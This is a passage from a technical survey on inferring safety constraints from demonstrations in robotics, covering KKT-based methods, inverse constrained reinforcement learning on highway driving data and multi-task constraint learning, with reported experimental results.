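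A complete band would be enough for navigation, because a robot taking steps of the same size could not reach the middle without landing in the band first. But the learned band usually has gaps. For example, when demonstrators minimize path length, no shorter route along a long straight edge of the obstacle has just one state inside it, so the learner cannot determine with certainty that the cells there are unsafe.

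Knowing the region's shape can fill these gaps. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, recovered a square obstacle exactly from two demonstrations when the learner knew the obstacle was a box. If two points are forbidden, so is everything in the box between them. They also tried a penalty of 0.15 for each step inside the obstacle, which reproduced both demonstrations but let some paths planned between new starts and goals cut through the obstacle. However, a learner that fits a box to an L-shaped obstacle may forbid the open floor in the corner of the L.

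### When the expert missed the shortcut

The argument fails if the expert overlooked the cheaper route or cared about something that the cost leaves out. Suppose B2 in the hand-worked grid is permitted but wet, and the expert avoids it to keep their shoes dry. The recordings would be the same, and the learner would wrongly conclude with certainty that B2 is forbidden. More recordings of the same expert would not correct the mistake, and a wheeled robot would keep taking an unnecessary detour around B2.

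One remedy is to add a tolerance δ. If a demonstration's cost may be up to 1+δ times the optimum, the learner counts a trajectory as forbidden only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1+δ. However, a tolerance also discards good evidence. In the grid, the first trip stops being informative once δ exceeds about 0.28, and the second once δ exceeds about 0.41. A tolerance of 0.5 would allow for the wet shoes, but the learner could no longer detect a real ban on B2 from these trips.

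Another remedy gives each cheaper trajectory a probability of being forbidden. Chou and colleagues tested this on people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated any trajectory more than 10% cheaper than the demonstration as certainly forbidden. Below 10%, the probability fell linearly to zero, so a trajectory 5% cheaper had a 50% probability of being forbidden. The resulting map had the largest error of any in the paper, which they expected because some trajectories would be mislabeled.

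The 2019 paper also lets the program leave some cheaper trajectories unexplained, but as few as possible. This helps when an expert's mistakes contradict other recordings, but it would not help with the wet cell, because the recordings agree with each other.

### Constraints that press on the demonstrator

A demonstration can be useful even if the demonstrator did not find the best route. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, assume only that no small change would improve the demonstration. Someone who walks round the left side of a building, unaware that the right side is shorter, can meet this condition. The learner then has no reason to infer that the right side is forbidden.

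Their method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a local optimum of a constrained problem normally satisfies. For a cost c(x) and a constraint g(x) ≤ 0, they require

∇c(x) + λ∇g(x) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg(x) = 0.

The multiplier λ measures how hard the constraint presses on the demonstrator, meaning how fast the cost would fall if the constraint loosened.

Suppose a robot is heading for a charger 5 metres along a corridor, and its cost at position x is (x − 5)². An unknown rule stops it from going beyond θ, so g(x) = x − θ. If the robot stops at 3 metres, the slope of the cost there is −4, so going further would have lowered the cost. The equation then requires λ = 4. Because λg(x) must be zero, θ must be exactly 3. If the robot reaches the charger, the slope and λ are both zero, and any limit of 5 metres or more, whether 6 or 600, would produce the same recording.

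In most homes and workplaces, many constraints never affect what the demonstrator does. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home. Unless the demonstrations touch every obstacle, the learner cannot guarantee that a new path is safe. The method therefore keeps every constraint that satisfies the KKT conditions, plans a path that is safe with a chosen probability, and updates its beliefs as the robot encounters obstacles.

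A learner that assumes less about the demonstrator also learns less. Anything it can prove forbidden by assuming the demonstrations are locally optimal, it can also prove by assuming they are globally optimal, but the reverse does not hold. In one example, two demonstrations went around a box. Under global optimality, the learner could prove that part of the box was forbidden, because the demonstrator had not taken better routes through it. Under local optimality, the learner could not be certain that any area was forbidden, because a thin forbidden line touching the middle of each path explained the demonstrations equally well.

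#### Imperfect people and unknown costs

Human demonstrations rarely satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, so the locally optimal method minimises how far they miss them. Chou and colleagues tested it on five human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, of a robot arm serving drinks. The arm had to avoid the furniture, keep the drink from spilling, and stay out of the space where its movements might seem aggressive to a customer. Solving for all 15 unknown parameters took 17.2 seconds. With imperfect demonstrations the method loses its formal guarantee, though the states it marked as certainly safe or unsafe still tended to be so.

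If the cost function is also uncertain, the learner can treat its weights as unknowns and accept only conclusions that hold for every allowed combination. The range of behaviour the weights can explain matters more than their number. In one test with 20 unknown weights, all of which had to penalise distance, the learner recovered the whole obstacle. In another with only two weights, which could be negative, it could prove nothing, because a demonstrator who wanted the longest possible path would have made the same detours without the obstacle.

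### Evidence from other policies

The methods so far need an explicit model of how the system moves. Without one, the learner has to find the higher-reward runs another way. Two methods from 2024 get them from policies (ways of choosing actions) that may break the rule.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, train a policy by trial and error and keep the runs that earn more reward than the demonstrations. Only some of the states in these runs are forbidden, so the method treats them all as unlabelled. It then marks as reliably forbidden any state that lies further than a chosen distance from the nearest demonstrated states. A classifier learns from these states and the demonstrations, the policy adapts to the new constraint, and the cycle repeats. To allow for imperfect experts,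 the user can require a run to beat the demonstration by a margin.

The method therefore uses distance from the demonstrations to choose which state to mark as forbidden. With a threshold of zero, it would forbid nearly every state that the experts never visited. In a task where a simulated arm had to avoid tall cylinders, one version found 94% of the forbidden space, and its policy broke the constraint in only 0.47% of steps. But only 48% of the space it marked as forbidden was actually forbidden. A second version found 99.9% of the forbidden space, but only 42% of what it marked was correct. A policy can therefore have a low violation rate even when the method has wrongly forbidden many states.

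ICSDICE, which Quan and colleagues published in 2024, trains without trial and error. According to Zhang and colleagues, it starts from expert recordings and a fixed set of recordings from other policies. It then constructs a pattern of state visits that would earn more reward than the expert's, and uses the difference between the two patterns to identify forbidden regions. This makes the evidence depend less on a distance threshold, but someone still has to collect recordings from policies that may violate the constraint.

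### Imagined runs in place of unsafe ones

Counterfactual KKT, the main method Zhang and colleagues propose, learns the constraint from safe expert recordings alone. It first trains a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then takes 24-step pieces of the demonstrations, adds random noise to the actions, and uses the network to predict where the altered actions would lead. The resulting counterfactual trajectories exist only inside the learned model.

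The method scores each altered run by adding its total reward to an estimate of the reward the expert would still collect from the final state. Without that estimate, a robot that lunged forward and was about to fall over might look successful. The method keeps the run if it scores higher than the expert's own actions do in the same model.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a run must break the constraint if the expert is globally optimal and both the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. If the altered run were permitted, following it and then continuing in the best permitted way would yield more reward than the optimal expert gets.

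#### The loss function

A second network learns a score ĉ for each state and action, where a positive score means forbidden. On the expert's steps, it minimises the average of

‖∇L‖² + 10·max(ĉ, 0)² + 0.01·(λĉ)² + 0.1·|ĉ|.

L combines the reward, the constraint score and the learned motion model for a single step. The first term is small when no slight change would improve that step, as the KKT conditions require. The second term penalises the network for marking an expert step as forbidden. The term with λ corresponds to the condition λg(x) = 0, and the last term keeps the network from giving every expert step a large negative score.

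For the imagined runs, the network minimises the average of

max(m − mean(ĉ), 0)²,

which pushes the mean score of each kept run above a positive margin m. The total loss is the sum of the two parts.

This only approximates the KKT conditions. In an exact solution, the multipliers at successive steps depend on each other. When Zhang and colleagues tried to include that dependence, training failed numerically on two tasks and the reward collapsed on the others, so they treat each step separately and calculate λ directly from ĉ.

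#### Results

Zhang and colleagues first tested a simpler version, which was given the form of the constraint but not its value. It combined a learned motion model with the earlier KKT method and used one expert trajectory per task. For a swimmer and a quadcopter avoiding round obstacles, it estimated squared radii of 0.0484 and 64, against true values of 0.04 and 64. For a simulated cheetah that had to stay above position −3, it estimated −2.98, while ICSDICE estimated −1.23. The KKT version was less accurate for an ant with the same limit. It estimated −2.05, which would rule out some permitted positions. ICSDICE's error was about the same size, but its estimate of −3.99 would allow some forbidden positions.

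The full method then had to find obstacles of unknown shape in four mazes. Each learned map's score was the area that both it and the true map marked as forbidden, divided by the area that either marked. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, an imitation method adapted to produce a map. Robots that planned with Counterfactual KKT's maps spent between 4% and 9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Robots that planned with the true map still spent up to 6% of their time there because they clipped corners.

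The hardest tests used five walking and running tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The constraint learner was trained on about 50,000 expert steps per task, while the other methods were also trained on 200,000 steps by weaker policies. The table gives the average number of steps that broke the true constraint in episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

| Robot | What the constraint forbids | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
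|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Joint speeds adding up to more than 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot-joint angle beyond 0.3 either way | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Cheetah | Position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT also earned more reward than ICSDICE on the second ant task and the hopper, but somewhat less on the other three. SMODICE broke the walker's speed limit less often, in 37.6 steps, but earned much less reward. IQ-Learn, another imitation method, averaged 6.3 violations on the first ant task, but earned a reward of 65, compared with 1,130 for Counterfactual KKT.

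Safe recordings were enough to learn the constraint, but not to train the robots in this test. Zhang and colleagues trained each robot's policy on the weaker policies' recordings, leaving out the steps that violated the learned constraint. They did this to match how the other methods work.

#### How well the premise held

Zhang and colleagues also checked the imagined runs against the true constraints. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the kept runs contained a real violation. These experts were near-optimal programs pursuing a known reward, which is the most favourable case for the argument. A person who overlooks shortcuts would probably produce more false alarms.

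None of the cheetah's kept runs broke the position limit on the first step, but 83% were beyond it by the last. A method that changed only one action and looked one step ahead would have missed these violations.

The two parts of the loss correct each other's errors. With the imagined runs alone, the network ranked forbidden states above permitted ones fairly well, but it rejected every step in the test recordings. With the KKT part alone, it was too permissive on four of the five tasks. With both parts, it came closer to the truth but was still too strict on all five. For the hopper, it accepted 24% of the test steps although 45% were permitted, so it rejected at least 47% of the permitted steps. This is likely in part because the loss raises the average score of a whole run, while the proof shows only that at least one of its states is forbidden. About a quarter of the states in the hopper's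 kept runs were permitted.

The method also depends on knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a neural network trained to predict reward values, the cheetah's violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5 steps. The KKT part uses the slope of the reward, and a network can predict the values well but get the slopes wrong. Training the network to also match the true slopes reduced the violations to 51.1. On the second ant task, violations were still 67.0 with this correction, compared with 15.3 under the true reward. The correction also requires the slopes of the true reward, which a learner would not have if the reward were unknown.

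## Highway traffic: rules that are usually kept, and strong preferences that look like rules

Most of the methods described so far assume that demonstrators never break a rule, but some highway drivers do. Most drivers keep a safe distance from the car in front, but a few follow too closely for a while. A learner that looks only for things nobody does would therefore conclude that tailgating is permitted. Drivers also avoid some things that no rule forbids, such as crawling along an empty road, because they gain nothing by doing them.

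Several groups have tested constraint inference on HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German highways. The recordings show real driving, but nobody knows exactly which limits the drivers were obeying, so inferred rules are hard to check.

### Human drivers or known limits

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, used about 100 human trips from one HighD scenario to look for a relation between a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. They had no true answer to compare the result with, so they could only check whether it looked sensible and agreed with the recorded trips.

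In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) used simulated drivers instead of human demonstrators so that the true constraint would be known. They chose a constraint and trained the drivers to obey it, either a speed limit of 40 m/s (144 km/h) or a minimum distance of 20 metres from other vehicles. The surrounding traffic came from HighD. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same driving task, with a minimum distance in one scenario and a maximum speed in the other.

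In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe their demonstrations as human trajectories, but they also say they prepared the data in the same way as the benchmark, which used simulated drivers.

| Study | Demonstrators | Constraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaurav and colleagues | About 100 human trips | Unknown relation between speed and gap | A boundary of about 3 to 4 seconds |
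| Liu and colleagues (benchmark) | Simulated drivers | Speed up to 40 m/s, or distance of at least 20 m | Scores for the reward and violations of the trained policy |
| *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | The benchmark's driving task | Maximum speed, or minimum distance | Scores for the reward and violations of the trained policy |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Described as human, but prepared as in the benchmark | Maximum speed, or minimum distance | Fewer violations and more reward than four other methods |

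Most of these outcomes describe how a trained policy drives, which is only indirect evidence about the learned rule. For example, a car that always stays 60 metres back will never break a 20-metre limit, whether or not that limit was learned.

### A classifier in place of a list

The greedy search for the most likely constraint adds forbidden states one at a time, which is impractical when speed and distance vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the list of forbidden states with a neural network ζ(s, a), which gives every state-action pair a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The score of a whole run is the product of its steps' scores, so one forbidden step rules out the run.

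The learner trains the network by comparing the demonstrations with runs of its own:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while obeying the current network.
2. Sample runs from that policy.
3. Raise the scores of steps that are more common in the demonstrations, and lower the scores of steps that are more common in the sampled runs.
4. Repeat with the updated network.

In step 3, the network's parameters move in the direction

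average of ∇log ζ(ξ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇log ζ(ξ̂) over the sampled runs.

Suppose the average demonstration has 20 steps at a gap of 50 metres and none at 10 metres, while the average sampled run has 20 steps at 50 metres and 6 at 10 metres. The two terms cancel at 50 metres, but only the second remains at 10 metres, so the score there falls. The sampled runs therefore serve as an estimate of what drivers would do without the rule. If neither the drivers nor the policy ever stop in the fast lane, neither term directly changes the score for stopping there, which then depends on how the network generalises from other states.

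Training a new policy after every update would be slow, so the method reuses old samples. It weights each sampled step by the ratio of its new score to its old one. If the score for tailgating drops from 0.8 to 0.4, each old tailgating step counts half as much. When the old and new policies differ too much, the method stops and draws new samples.

The network also needs a regulariser, a term that discourages needless prohibitions. With few recordings, a flexible network can raise the likelihood by approving the recorded trips and rejecting almost everything else. It might accept gaps of 50 and 52 metres but reject 51, because no recorded car happened to be at that distance. The regulariser is

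−δ Σ |1 − ζ(ξ)|,

where the sum covers both the demonstrations and the sampled runs, and δ is a constant below 1. It penalises the network for every run it rejects, which favours the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the demonstrations.

The paper covers only hard constraints. In practice it allows the policy a very small total cost, because the network's scores never reach exactly 1 and a limit of zero would rule out every policy.

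### How exceptions change the evidence

A single recorded violation is fatal to a rule that drivers are supposed to keep without exception. For a rule that drivers usually keep, it only weakens the evidence. Suppose drivers tailgate on a share p of their trips if there is no rule and on a smaller share q if there is one. If k of n recorded trips include tailgating, the evidence favours the rule by a factor of

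(q/p)^k × ((1−q)/(1−p))^(n−k).

The table uses p = 20%, q = 2% and 100 trips. For the rule without exceptions, q is zero.

| Trips with tailgating | Factor for a rule without exceptions | Factor for a rule that drivers usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 billion | 650 million |
| 2 | 0 | 4.3 million |
| 5 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.009 |

Each violation divides the value in the last column by about 12. After two violations the evidence for a rule is still overwhelming, but after ten the evidence favours there being no rule by more than 100 to 1.

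These factors depend on the assumption that drivers without a rule would tailgate on 20% of trips. But drivers who have no rule and just dislike tailgating might do it on only 2% of trips, the same rate as drivers who usually keep a rule. The factor between those two explanations is then 1, and more trips of the same kind will not change it.

Trips on which drivers had more to gain from tailgating could help distinguish a rule from a preference. If people who are late for a flight still keep their distance, a mild dislike of tailgating is a less plausible explanation. But drone recordings contain only the movements of the cars, so they don't show who was in a hurry.

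### A limit on average cost

Gaurav and colleagues look for a soft constraint. A neural network gives each step a cost between 0 and 1, and the average total cost per trip, with later steps counting slightly less, must not exceed a threshold β. In the HighD experiment, β was 0.1. If 2 in 100 drivers tailgated for five steps at the full cost of 1 and all other steps had no cost, the average would be just under 0.1. The learner could therefore give tailgating a high cost even though two drivers did it.

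The method alternates between training a policy and adjusting the cost function. It first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible within the current cost limit. It then changes the cost function to make its own policies as costly as possible, while keeping the average cost of the demonstrations at or below β. Policies that behave differently from the drivers gradually come to exceed the cost limit.

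Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the expert. They assume that the number of policies is finite and that no other policy earns exactly the expert's reward. However, the proof relies on a cost function that would make little sense as a traffic rule. Each step's cost is proportional to its reward, scaled so that the expert's total cost is exactly the limit, β, and any policy that earns more than the expert exceeds it. A rule against making better progress than the recorded drivers would therefore explain their behaviour perfectly, so matching the drivers does not show that the learner has found the rule they followed.

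The practical version does not have this guarantee. It raises the average cost of a mixture of its past policies, which is easier to compute. It also gives less weight to sampled runs that resemble the demonstrations, because otherwise it would raise and lower the cost of the same states at once.

The learned rule also depends partly on β, the tolerance for violations, which the researcher has to choose. In tests on small grids, raising β from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 led the method to assign high costs to more states and made the learned constraint less accurate.

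A constraint can sometimes be learned more accurately when a few of the demonstrators' moves go wrong. On one grid, the mean squared error of the learned constraint was 0.08 when every move went as planned, 0.02 when 10% of moves slipped in a random direction, and 0.08 again when half of them did. Gaurav and colleagues explain that occasional slips take the demonstrators through more states, while frequent slips make their behaviour a poor guide to what they were trying to avoid.

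#### The gap between cars

On HighD, Gaurav and colleagues compared their average-cost method with the classifier method and an adapted imitation method. All three inferred that drivers must leave a longer gap at higher speeds. At 72 km/h, the inferred minimum was roughly 60 to 80 metres between the centres of the two cars, or 3 to 4 seconds of driving. Near 144 km/h, it was 125 to 150 metres with the average-cost method and 160 to 180 metres with the other two.

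These distances look more like habits than safety limits. A common rule of thumb in Germany is to leave half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 36 metres at 72 km/h. The learned minimum is well above that, even after allowing for the length of a car. The drivers may have preferred more space, or traffic may have been light enough that few of them had reason to get closer. An automated car that treated 60 metres as a strict minimum could have trouble merging into dense traffic.

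The two other methods also assigned high costs to some very long gaps, probably because the drivers had not been that far behind another car. A rule against leaving too much space is implausible. Both methods also rejected more of the states the human drivers had been in.

#### Lane changes

Gaurav and colleagues ran a second test with human drivers, using about 1,000 lane changes from ExiD, another set of German highway recordings. They looked for a limit on sideways speed that depends on the distance to the target lane. Their method inferred that a car 10 metres from the lane must move towards it at 1 m/s or more, while a car 2.5 metres away may move in either direction. The other two methods found no satisfactory constraint.

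This result is a sensible description of a lane change but weak evidence of a rule. The researchers kept only recordings in which a car completed a single lane change with no traffic in the target lane, so a car that drifted away from the target lane and stayed in its own could not have entered the sample. Much of the absence of such drifting therefore comes from this selection and from the drivers' goal, since someone who wants to move left has little reason to steer right.

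#### Penalties on features

Another kind of soft constraint makes unwanted behaviour less likely without limiting its average. Gaurav and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Glazier and colleagues as adding a learned negative reward to the known reward. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier and colleagues learn such penalties for states, actions and features. A penalty on a feature such as "less than a second behind the next car" applies on every road, including roads with no demonstrations.

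### Whether a penalty is enough

If a penalty can represent a soft rule, inferring constraints may not require a separate method. Hugessen and colleagues point out that the usual methods search simultaneously for a cost function c, a weight λ that makes the cost matter enough, and a policy that maximises the reward minus λc. If the learner can choose any positive multiple of a cost function, the search for c already includes every possible λc, so searching separately for λ adds nothing.

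The possible cost functions must form a convex cone. A classifier with scores between 0 and 1 does not meet this condition, because it can express a cost of 0.5 but not of 5. The theorem that reduces the problem to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the set of policies is compact and that rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same fixed features. Large neural networks satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea in practice.

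They used five simulated robots and the expert demonstrations from the benchmark, with five training runs per robot. They measured how much reward a policy earned before its first violation and the share of its runs that included a violation. Their best version of the penalty method earned significantly more than a standard constraint method on all four summary statistics, and had a significantly lower violation rate on three of them. A basic version also had a lower violation rate on three, but its advantage in reward was not always significant.

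Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that penalties are always better. Results varied widely between training runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to train their policies. When they tried to rebuild the constraint method with their own training algorithm, it performed poorly, so part of the gap may come from something other than how each method represents a rule.

They also tested datasets for a simulated cheetah in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the rule at least once. Both methods still trained policies with almost no violations. The penalty method had a higher average reward at all three levels, but the difference was significant only at 20%. One bad step is enough for a demonstration to count as a violation, so even the 80% dataset may have consisted mostly of permitted behaviour.

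#### Taking the rule to a new task

The dispute matters most when the learner faces a new task because, as Yue and colleagues proved, a change in the reward or the environment can cancel a learned penalty.

Hugessen and colleagues answer that the learned function can still serve as a constraint. The new learner reuses the function but finds a new weight for it, large enough to keep the total cost within its limit. In their survey, Liu and colleagues object that separating a cost from its weight requires solving the original constrained problem, so the shortcut may save little work.

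For a hard constraint, the new learner needs only to identify which steps have a positive cost. This can fail in practice because a network might give ordinary driving a cost of 0.01, and a limit of zero would then forbid it. For a soft constraint, the learner also needs the limit. It could use the average cost of the demonstrations, but this would be too strict if the drivers had stayed well below what the rule allowed.

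### When there are enough demonstrations

A learner with few recordings is safer if it infers strict constraints, but it may then forbid harmless behaviour. The benchmark's variational method estimates a range of plausible constraints but acts on their average. Subramanian and colleagues instead let the user choose a confidence level, and aim to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

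One example is the share of people who would consider a manoeuvre safe. The learner doesn't know this share, so a neural network compares the manoeuvre with each demonstration and produces a Beta distribution over the share's possible values. The method then uses a low value from that distribution, which at 90% confidence is the value that the true share has a 90% chance of exceeding.

If every comparison fully supports the manoeuvre, one demonstration gives a distribution with parameters 2 and 1, and the method uses a value of 0.32. The value rises to 0.79 with nine demonstrations and 0.98 with 99, so the same manoeuvre becomes acceptable as the evidence for it grows.

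This also provides a test of whether there are enough demonstrations:

1. Choose a confidence level and the reward that the policy should reach.
2. Infer a constraint at that confidence level and train a policy under it.
3. If the policy earns too little, collect more demonstrations and repeat.

The test works because too few demonstrations make the constraint too strict, which lowers the reward. But the target reward must be achievable under the true constraint, or no number of demonstrations will be enough. The kind of demonstration also matters, since another hundred trips in light traffic would show little about how close drivers get to other cars in a jam.

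Subramanian and colleagues tried 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations of a simulated walker at 80% confidence. The violation rate eventually fell below 20% in each case, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. On the two HighD tasks, at 70% confidence, they reported lower violation rates and higher rewards than the four methods they compared against.

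They treat a violation rate below 20% as consistent with 80% confidence, but the two figures measure different things. The confidence level is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough, and the violation rate is the share of runs that break the true constraint. If the learned gap were a metre too short, a car that always drove at that gap would break the true limit on every trip. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on four of five simulated robots, but not on a pendulum task that was also difficult for other methods.

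### Human demonstrators with a known rule

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) had both human demonstrators and a known rule, whereas the highway studies had only one or the other. People used a keyboard to steer simulated robots through four tasks, and the simulator measured a safety cost that the learning methods had no access to. Each method received the same 40 demonstrations per task.

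The paper's own method, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations, rather than inferring an explicit constraint. In familiar states, the robot pursues the task reward. In unfamiliar ones, it receives a penalty equal to the logarithm of the estimated probability, about −0.7 at 50% and −4.6 at 1%. The method also discourages estimates of future reward that are higher for an unfamiliar state than for a matching demonstrated one.

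The table lists the average reward, then the average safety cost. The variational method comes from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues.

| Task | People | No constraint | Variational method | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 |
| Circle within a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 |
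| Push an object with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

Constraint inference worked best on the circling task, where the only rule was to stay within a boundary. An unconstrained robot crosses that boundary constantly, so the lack of crossings in the human runs is strong evidence for the rule. On the task with obstacles, the variational method's average cost was higher than an unconstrained robot's.

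SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained robot, and its average cost was lower than the classifier method's on every task. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that it offers a better balance than the variational method, which became so restrictive on the two car tasks that it failed at them. But SafeQIL's average reward was also negative on both. It treats unfamiliar states as risky whether people avoided them on purpose or had no reason to go there, which may explain why it earned less reward than the people on three of the four tasks.

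Each method had only three training runs, and some results varied greatly between runs. SafeQIL's cost on the button task was 70 with a standard deviation of 73. The people had a cost of zero on every task, and no learned policy matched that on any task.

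## Experts with several tasks: forbidden states and states nobody needed

A learner that watches people do a single task has trouble telling a forbidden state from one the task never required. Watching a second task can help. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) starts from the example of a friend using your kitchen. You expect your friend not to break your plates, whether they are making toast or washing up. This rule is unstated and doesn't depend on the task, so a learner can look for it in demonstrations of several tasks at once.

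### Why one task is not enough

Suppose a robot watches an expert make toast. The expert never breaks a plate, never turns on the tap and never opens the oven, but only breaking plates is against the rules. To find out what the expert is avoiding, the robot trains its own policy to make toast as fast as possible. This policy throws the plates onto the table and breaks one in 30% of runs. It also turns on the tap in 5% of runs and opens the oven in 5%, because its training includes some random exploration.

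The robot then looks for a constraint that costs its own policy more than it costs the expert. If each state s has a cost c(s) between 0 and 1, the score of a constraint is

Σ (policy's visits to s − expert's visits to s) × c(s).

The constraint scores best when it gives the full cost of 1 to every state that the policy visits more often than the expert does. The difference for the tap is only 0.05, but it is positive, so the robot forbids the tap along with the broken plates. Kim and colleagues point out that this problem is general, because many training methods reward a policy for acting randomly. The policy then has some chance of reaching every reachable state, so the best-scoring constraint forbids everything the expert never visited.

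Now the robot also watches an expert wash up. The table gives the average number of visits per run.

| State | Toast: expert / robot | Dishes: expert / robot | Learned from toast alone | Learned from both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate broken | 0 / 0.30 | 0 / 0.40 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tap running | 0 / 0.05 | 1 / 1 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Oven open | 0 / 0.05 | 0 / 0.05 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

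The second task shows that the tap is permitted. The oven stays forbidden until somebody bakes.

In the basic calculation, a new task can raise p, the chance of the act if no rule forbids it. Someone making toast hardly ever needs the tap, so even a hundred runs without it are almost no evidence of a rule. Someone washing up would use it 99% of the time if no rule forbade it, so a single run without it would favour a rule by a factor of 100.

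Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem differently, by keeping only imagined runs that would have earned more than the expert's. A run that differs from the expert's only by a pointless look in the oven earns no more, so they do not treat it as evidence that looking in the oven is forbidden.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues treat constraint learning as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. One side is a policy that seeks reward. The other is a constraint that penalises the policy as heavily as possible relative to the expert. Let J(π, r) be the average total reward of a policy π over a run, and J(π, c) its average total cost. For a single task, the algorithm repeats two steps:

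1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost J(π, c) no higher than the expert's cost J(π_E, c).
2. Choose the constraint c that maximises the average of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) over all the policies trained so far, minus a regularising term that keeps the choice stable.

In the first step, an inner loop trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, raising the weight λ when the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowering it when the policy stays below. In the second step, averaging over all earlier policies keeps the search from cycling through the same constraints. A constraint based only on the latest policy might forbid breaking plates, then allow it again once the policy started breaking glasses.

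#### What the guarantee covers

According to the paper's first theorem, at least one of the constraints found this way leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert, and whose cost under the true constraint exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T. Here T is the number of steps in a run, and ε̄ measures how much better, per step, a single fixed constraint could have scored than the ones the algorithm chose. As the number of rounds grows, ε̄ approaches zero.

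The limit equals the expert's own cost, so the expert always meets it, and the best policy within it gets at least as much reward as the expert does. As for safety, each policy obeys the constraint used to train it, so the chosen constraints score at most zero. The true constraint cannot score much higher than they do, so the policies cannot, on average, break it much more than the expert does.

Unlike the argument from better routes, this proof does not need an optimal expert, but it covers only the task in the demonstrations. It also holds for a constraint that forbids everything the expert never did. Under that constraint, the robot could still make perfect toast without touching the tap or the oven. The mistake would appear only when someone asked it to wash up, which requires the tap.

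#### Tests with one task

Kim and colleagues tested the single-task version on a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. One constraint limited its speed to 0.75, and the other kept it on one side of a sloping line. The demonstrations were 20 runs of a policy trained under the true constraint. The learner was given the general form of each constraint and had to find the speed limit or the slope of the line.

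They compared their method with an adaptation of the sampling method by Chou and colleagues. Sampling trajectories evenly was impractical with more than 1,000 steps per run and about 30 state variables, so the adapted version used reinforcement learning to search for higher-reward runs and estimated the constraint only once. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Constraint | Method | Error in the constraint | Reward compared with the expert | True cost compared with the expert |
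|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Game, ten rounds | 0.000 | 72 higher | 134 lower |
| Position | Adapted sampling method | 0.311 | 385 lower | 1,958 higher |
| Speed | Game, ten rounds | 0.006 | 47 higher | 22 higher |
| Speed | Adapted sampling method | 0.246 | 28 higher | 135 higher |

The speed error was 0.249 after the first round of the game, about the same as the adapted method's, so most of the improvement came from repeating the two steps. The results are weaker evidence about the original sampling method, because this comparison replaced the search it relies on.

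In another test, the researchers added random noise to the expert's actions. The learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policy still received more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

### One constraint for many tasks

The multi-task version assumes that the environment and the rule stay the same while the reward changes between tasks. It trains a separate policy for each task and chooses the constraint with the best average score across tasks, considering only constraints under which every expert's cost is zero or less. In the kitchen example, costs cannot be negative, so running the tap must have zero cost because the expert who washes up does it.

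Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze of 100 cells, 36 of them walls. The simulated robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one broke the hidden constraint. There were ten tasks, one for each cell in the right-hand column, each with two possible starting points on the left. The researchers compared a network trained on a single task, two ways of combining ten such networks, and one network trained on all ten tasks together. The counts below come from the published maps.

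| Training | Walls found, out of 36 | Open cells marked as walls, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 36 | 15 |
| Ten separate networks, averaged | 36 | 16 |
| Ten separate networks, taking the highest value | 36 | 33 |
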